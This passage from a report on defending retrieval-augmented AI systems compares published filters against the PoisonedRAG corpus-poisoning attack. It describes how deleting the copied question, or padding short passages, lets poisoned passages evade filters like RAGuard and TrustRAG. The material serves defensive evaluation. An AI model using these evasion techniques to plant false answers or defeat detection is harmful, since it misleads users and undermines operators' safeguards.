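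The next table gives the false-positive rates for the PoisonedRAG attack, averaged over the four corpora, and the average time per question on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. "Intended" is the false-positive rate that the filter's threshold rule should produce.

| Defence | Intended false positives | Measured false positives | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (surprising text) | 1% | 0.3% | 503 ms |
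| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% | 487 ms |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% | 0.4 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | none | 24.4% | 125 ms |
| RAGDefender | none | 5.7% | 19 ms |
| Contradiction check | none | 42.0% | 7,258 ms |
| Duplicate filter | none | 3.9% | 0.4 ms |
| Own scorer, threshold 0.5 | none | 2.1% | 6 ms |
| Own scorer, cost rule | none | 2.6% | 12 ms |
| Own scorer, cost rule and source trust | none | 2.6% | 12 ms |

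DRS removed ten times as many good passages as its threshold should allow. Four of the seven published filters have no intended rate for removing good passages, so an operator can't tell in advance how many they will remove.

False-positive rates for the same filter also differ between studies. For TrustRAG on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack, the RAGuard paper reports 55%, while Kumar and Sahaym measured 15% for TrustRAG's first stage. The studies gave the filter different passages and may have tested different parts of TrustRAG, so neither rate depends on the filter alone.

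The contradiction check, modelled on ReliabilityRAG, took more than seven seconds per question because a model compares many pairs of texts. A graphics chip would shorten this. Wei and colleagues timed complete systems on such chips, using Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary RAG took about 0.4 seconds per question, Astute RAG 1.6 times as long, TrustRAG about twice as long and RobustRAG 3.4 times as long. Their own system, ShieldRAG, was the slowest, at about two seconds.

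An operator can run a fast check on every question and a slow one only when the fast check finds something suspicious. If that happened for 5% of questions, the contradiction check would add an average of about 0.4 seconds. But one customer in twenty would still wait more than seven seconds.

### Deleting the copied question

The miss rates depended heavily on how the researchers made the poisoned passages. PoisonedRAG's published program puts the targeted question, word for word, at the start of every passage it plants. That helps the passage rank high, but a filter can easily find the copied question.

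Kumar and Sahaym describe a set of poisoned passages with two numbers that anyone can calculate without running a defence. One is the share of poisoned passages that contain the question verbatim. The other is the share whose length is normal for the corpus, meaning between the 5th and 95th percentiles of good passages.

| Corpus | Contain the question | Have a normal length |
|---|---|---|
| General | 100% | 100% |
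| Medical | 100% | 0% |
| Financial | 100% | 91% |
| Legal | 100% | 0% |

On the medical corpus, four of the eight scoring methods (counting the researchers' scorer once) missed no poisoned passages. A program that only counted words also missed none and removed no good passages, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a filter can recognise false medical claims.

For the general corpus, the researchers had the original PoisonedRAG passages, so they could delete only the copied question from each. The search retrieved 93% of the shortened passages, down from 99% of the originals, so the attack remained usable. The table shows the share of poisoned passages each filter missed at its own threshold.

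| Defence | With the copied question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| Contradiction check | 93.5% | 86.6% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Own scorer, threshold 0.5 | 1.5% | 11.8% |

RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so a better threshold would not have solved the problem. RAGuard still missed 80% of the poisoned passages at a threshold set to remove 5% of good ones.

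The RAGuard paper reports a miss rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.8% on Natural Questions. Kumar and Sahaym measured a miss rate of 19.1%, even when the passages contained a copy of the question. They had to rebuild the filter from its description and used a smaller corpus, which may explain the difference. They could not determine whether the passages in the original tests also contained the question, because RAGuard's developers had not published their code.

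### Padding short passages

In the medical corpus, the poisoned passages were easy to spot because they had only about 42 words, much shorter than the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to a normal length with shuffled words from clean passages, and the search still retrieved 96% of them.

Before the padding, their own scorer missed none of these poisoned passages. After it, the scorer still ranked most of them above most good passages, with an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them because they scored below its deployed threshold. A threshold set to remove 5% of good passages would have cut the miss rate to 32.1%.

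The scorer had learned to treat short passages as poisoned and gave length too much weight. When the researchers removed length from its inputs, it missed only 2.6% of the padded passages. But when they padded the passages and also deleted the copied question, no version of the scorer caught more than about 1%. The full version's AUROC was then about 0.5, no better than guessing, so no threshold could have helped.

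The padding can mislead a tester. With ordinary clean sentences as padding, the perplexity filter missed 36% of the poisoned passages and RAGuard missed 52%. With shuffled words, neither missed any, because GPT-2 assigns shuffled words a low probability. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym presented the perplexity filter's failure as a main result. They withdrew that claim after this comparison showed that the padding's meaning mattered as well as its length.

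These easy clues also make it impossible to test a rule for choosing thresholds. Across 26 combinations of corpus and attack, the researchers compared the fixed threshold of 0.5 with the cost rule, with and without source trust. In 12 of the combinations, all three made the same decisions because almost all the scores were close to 0 or 1. Two of the 12 used r = 1, for which the cost rule gives 0.5 anyway. The rule made a difference when scores were less extreme. On padded legal passages, it lowered the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% and raised the false-positive rate from 4.1% to 8.1%. At the assumed costs, this cut total harm by 38%.

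### A survey of 21 evaluations and the limits of the study

Kumar and Sahaym also examined how 21 published evaluations had made their poisoned passages. Eight used passages that contained the question. Five others used passages with a different clue, such as unusual length or a text repeated up to ten times. In one, every clean passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two used passages without the question, and too little was published about the remaining six to tell.

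Twelve of the 21 papers reported no false-positive rate at the threshold they used. Three tested passages without the copied question but reported only attack success, so a reader can't tell how many good passages the filters removed.

The study has weaknesses, most of which the researchers list. Each result rests on 40 test questions, one small embedding model and corpora about a hundredth the size of those in many other studies. For three of the corpora, the researchers generated the poisoned passages from templates. They set several thresholds from at most 200 good passages, so a 99th percentile is just the second-highest score. They also rebuilt all seven published filters in the main comparison themselves. An error in an early version of one of these, DRS, made it block 94.5% of good medical passages, compared with 3.5% after the correction.

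Their two numbers are better at predicting which corpora will give near-perfect results than at predicting how a particular filter will do. The prediction was wrong for 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence. In these tests, the source labels alone separated the poisoned passages from the good ones, so the source-trust results are not evidence of detection either.

A change from 19% to 76% is far too large to be chance, even with only 40 questions, and it came from the original attack's own text. The exact miss rates could differ considerably in a larger corpus.

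### What this means for overlap, clusters and contradictions

The results on overlap with the question are the most doubtful. RAGuard's similarity test and the upper bound in ShieldRAG's word-overlap filter both look for passages that match the question too closely, and PoisonedRAG's passages are easy to detect this way because they contain a copy of the question. ShieldRAG's overall results are less affected than its filter results, because its tests also included two other attacks and its later stages don't depend on the copied question.

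Deleting the copied question weakens clustering filters less. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the released programs on ten passages per question, TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of poisoned passages before the deletion and 98.0% after it, while RAGDefender removed 88% before and 83% after. PoisonedRAG's five passages for a question still resemble each other without the copied question.

When only five passages were retrieved and nearly all were poisoned, TrustRAG's first stage had a high removal rate, but it also left the model nothing to read for 84 of 100 questions.

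It is still uncertain how well clustering works against attackers who vary their text. After the medical passages were padded with shuffled words, TrustRAG's first stage missed 83% of them, up from none. RAGDefender missed 15%, but it also removed 36% of the good passages. GuardRAG was not in the study, but it also relies on passages resembling each other. It can also fail without an attack: when Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases to the corpus, it removed more than a third of good passages.

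The mathematical results on contradictions still hold. RobustRAG's certificate limits the effect of a given number of forged passages, regardless of their content, wording or length. The measured results for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG are less certain, because both evaluations used passages that repeated the false text several times, which real attackers may not do.

The contradiction check did very badly in the comparison, missing 93.5% of poisoned passages on the general corpus and removing 46% of good ones. But about half of each list was poisoned, and ReliabilityRAG needs a majority of good passages. The test confirms that the method fails without that majority, but it does not overturn the good results from lists with one false passage among ten.

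### What an evaluation should report

Kumar and Sahaym conclude that reports of detection results should describe the poisoned passages and give the false-positive rate at the deployed threshold. The description should state what share of the poisoned passages contain the question and how long the poisoned passages are compared with good ones. It should describe the passages as the attack inserts them, since PoisonedRAG's published files leave out the question that its program adds.

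The tester should then remove at least two such clues separately and report the results even when nothing changes. Deleting the question barely affected the researchers' scorer on medical passages, while padding made it miss nearly everything. On financial passages, deleting the question raised the miss rate by 42 percentage points, and padding raised it by only one. A tester who tried just one change could have drawn the wrong conclusion on either corpus. After each change, the tester must also check that the search still retrieves the passage and that the passage still contains the false claim.

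Comparisons between filters should use the same false-positive rate. If one filter misses 10% of poisoned passages and removes 1% of good ones, and another misses 5% and removes 20%, most operators would be better off with the first, despite its higher miss rate. If scores are presented as probabilities, the evaluation should report how well they match the actual share of poisoned passages. The evaluation should also give the number of distinct scores, because a check that produces only two has only one useful threshold.

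The number of good passages in the test matters more than many papers acknowledge. If a check removes none of 200 good passages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number tested. At the shop's 100,000 passages a month, that would mean about 1,500 false positives. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 good passages with no false positives, and more if many of the passages come from the same questions.

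An evaluation also has to measure the answers, because removing passages can create new errors. Dahal and Xiong recommend recording four answers to each question: with and without poison, and with and without the defence. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, their version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies but added it to 20 others. They read all 40 and confirmed 16 of the improvements and 6 of the new errors. Most of the other 14 replies that gained the false answer mentioned it only to question or reject it.

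The scoring method can reverse a comparison between defenses. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, string matching counted 46 successful attacks against TrustRAG and 42 against a keyword method adapted from RobustRAG. A language-model judge counted 7 against TrustRAG and 20 against the keyword method. By the judge's count, an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence made things worse, raising endorsements on HotpotQA from 35 to 61 in 100.

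The test without an attack best reflects an ordinary day. It should measure the share of correct answers with and without the defence, the good passages lost and the added delay. Suppressing hubs by centring, for example, stopped nearly all the planted vectors on HotpotQA but lost two in five of the correct search results. The effect on accuracy also depends on the language model. When Wei and colleagues ran TrustRAG on clean Natural Questions passages, accuracy rose from 82% to 93% with GPT-4o but fell from 79% to 76% with Llama-3.1-8B. An operator therefore has to repeat this test with the model, corpus and questions that the system will use.
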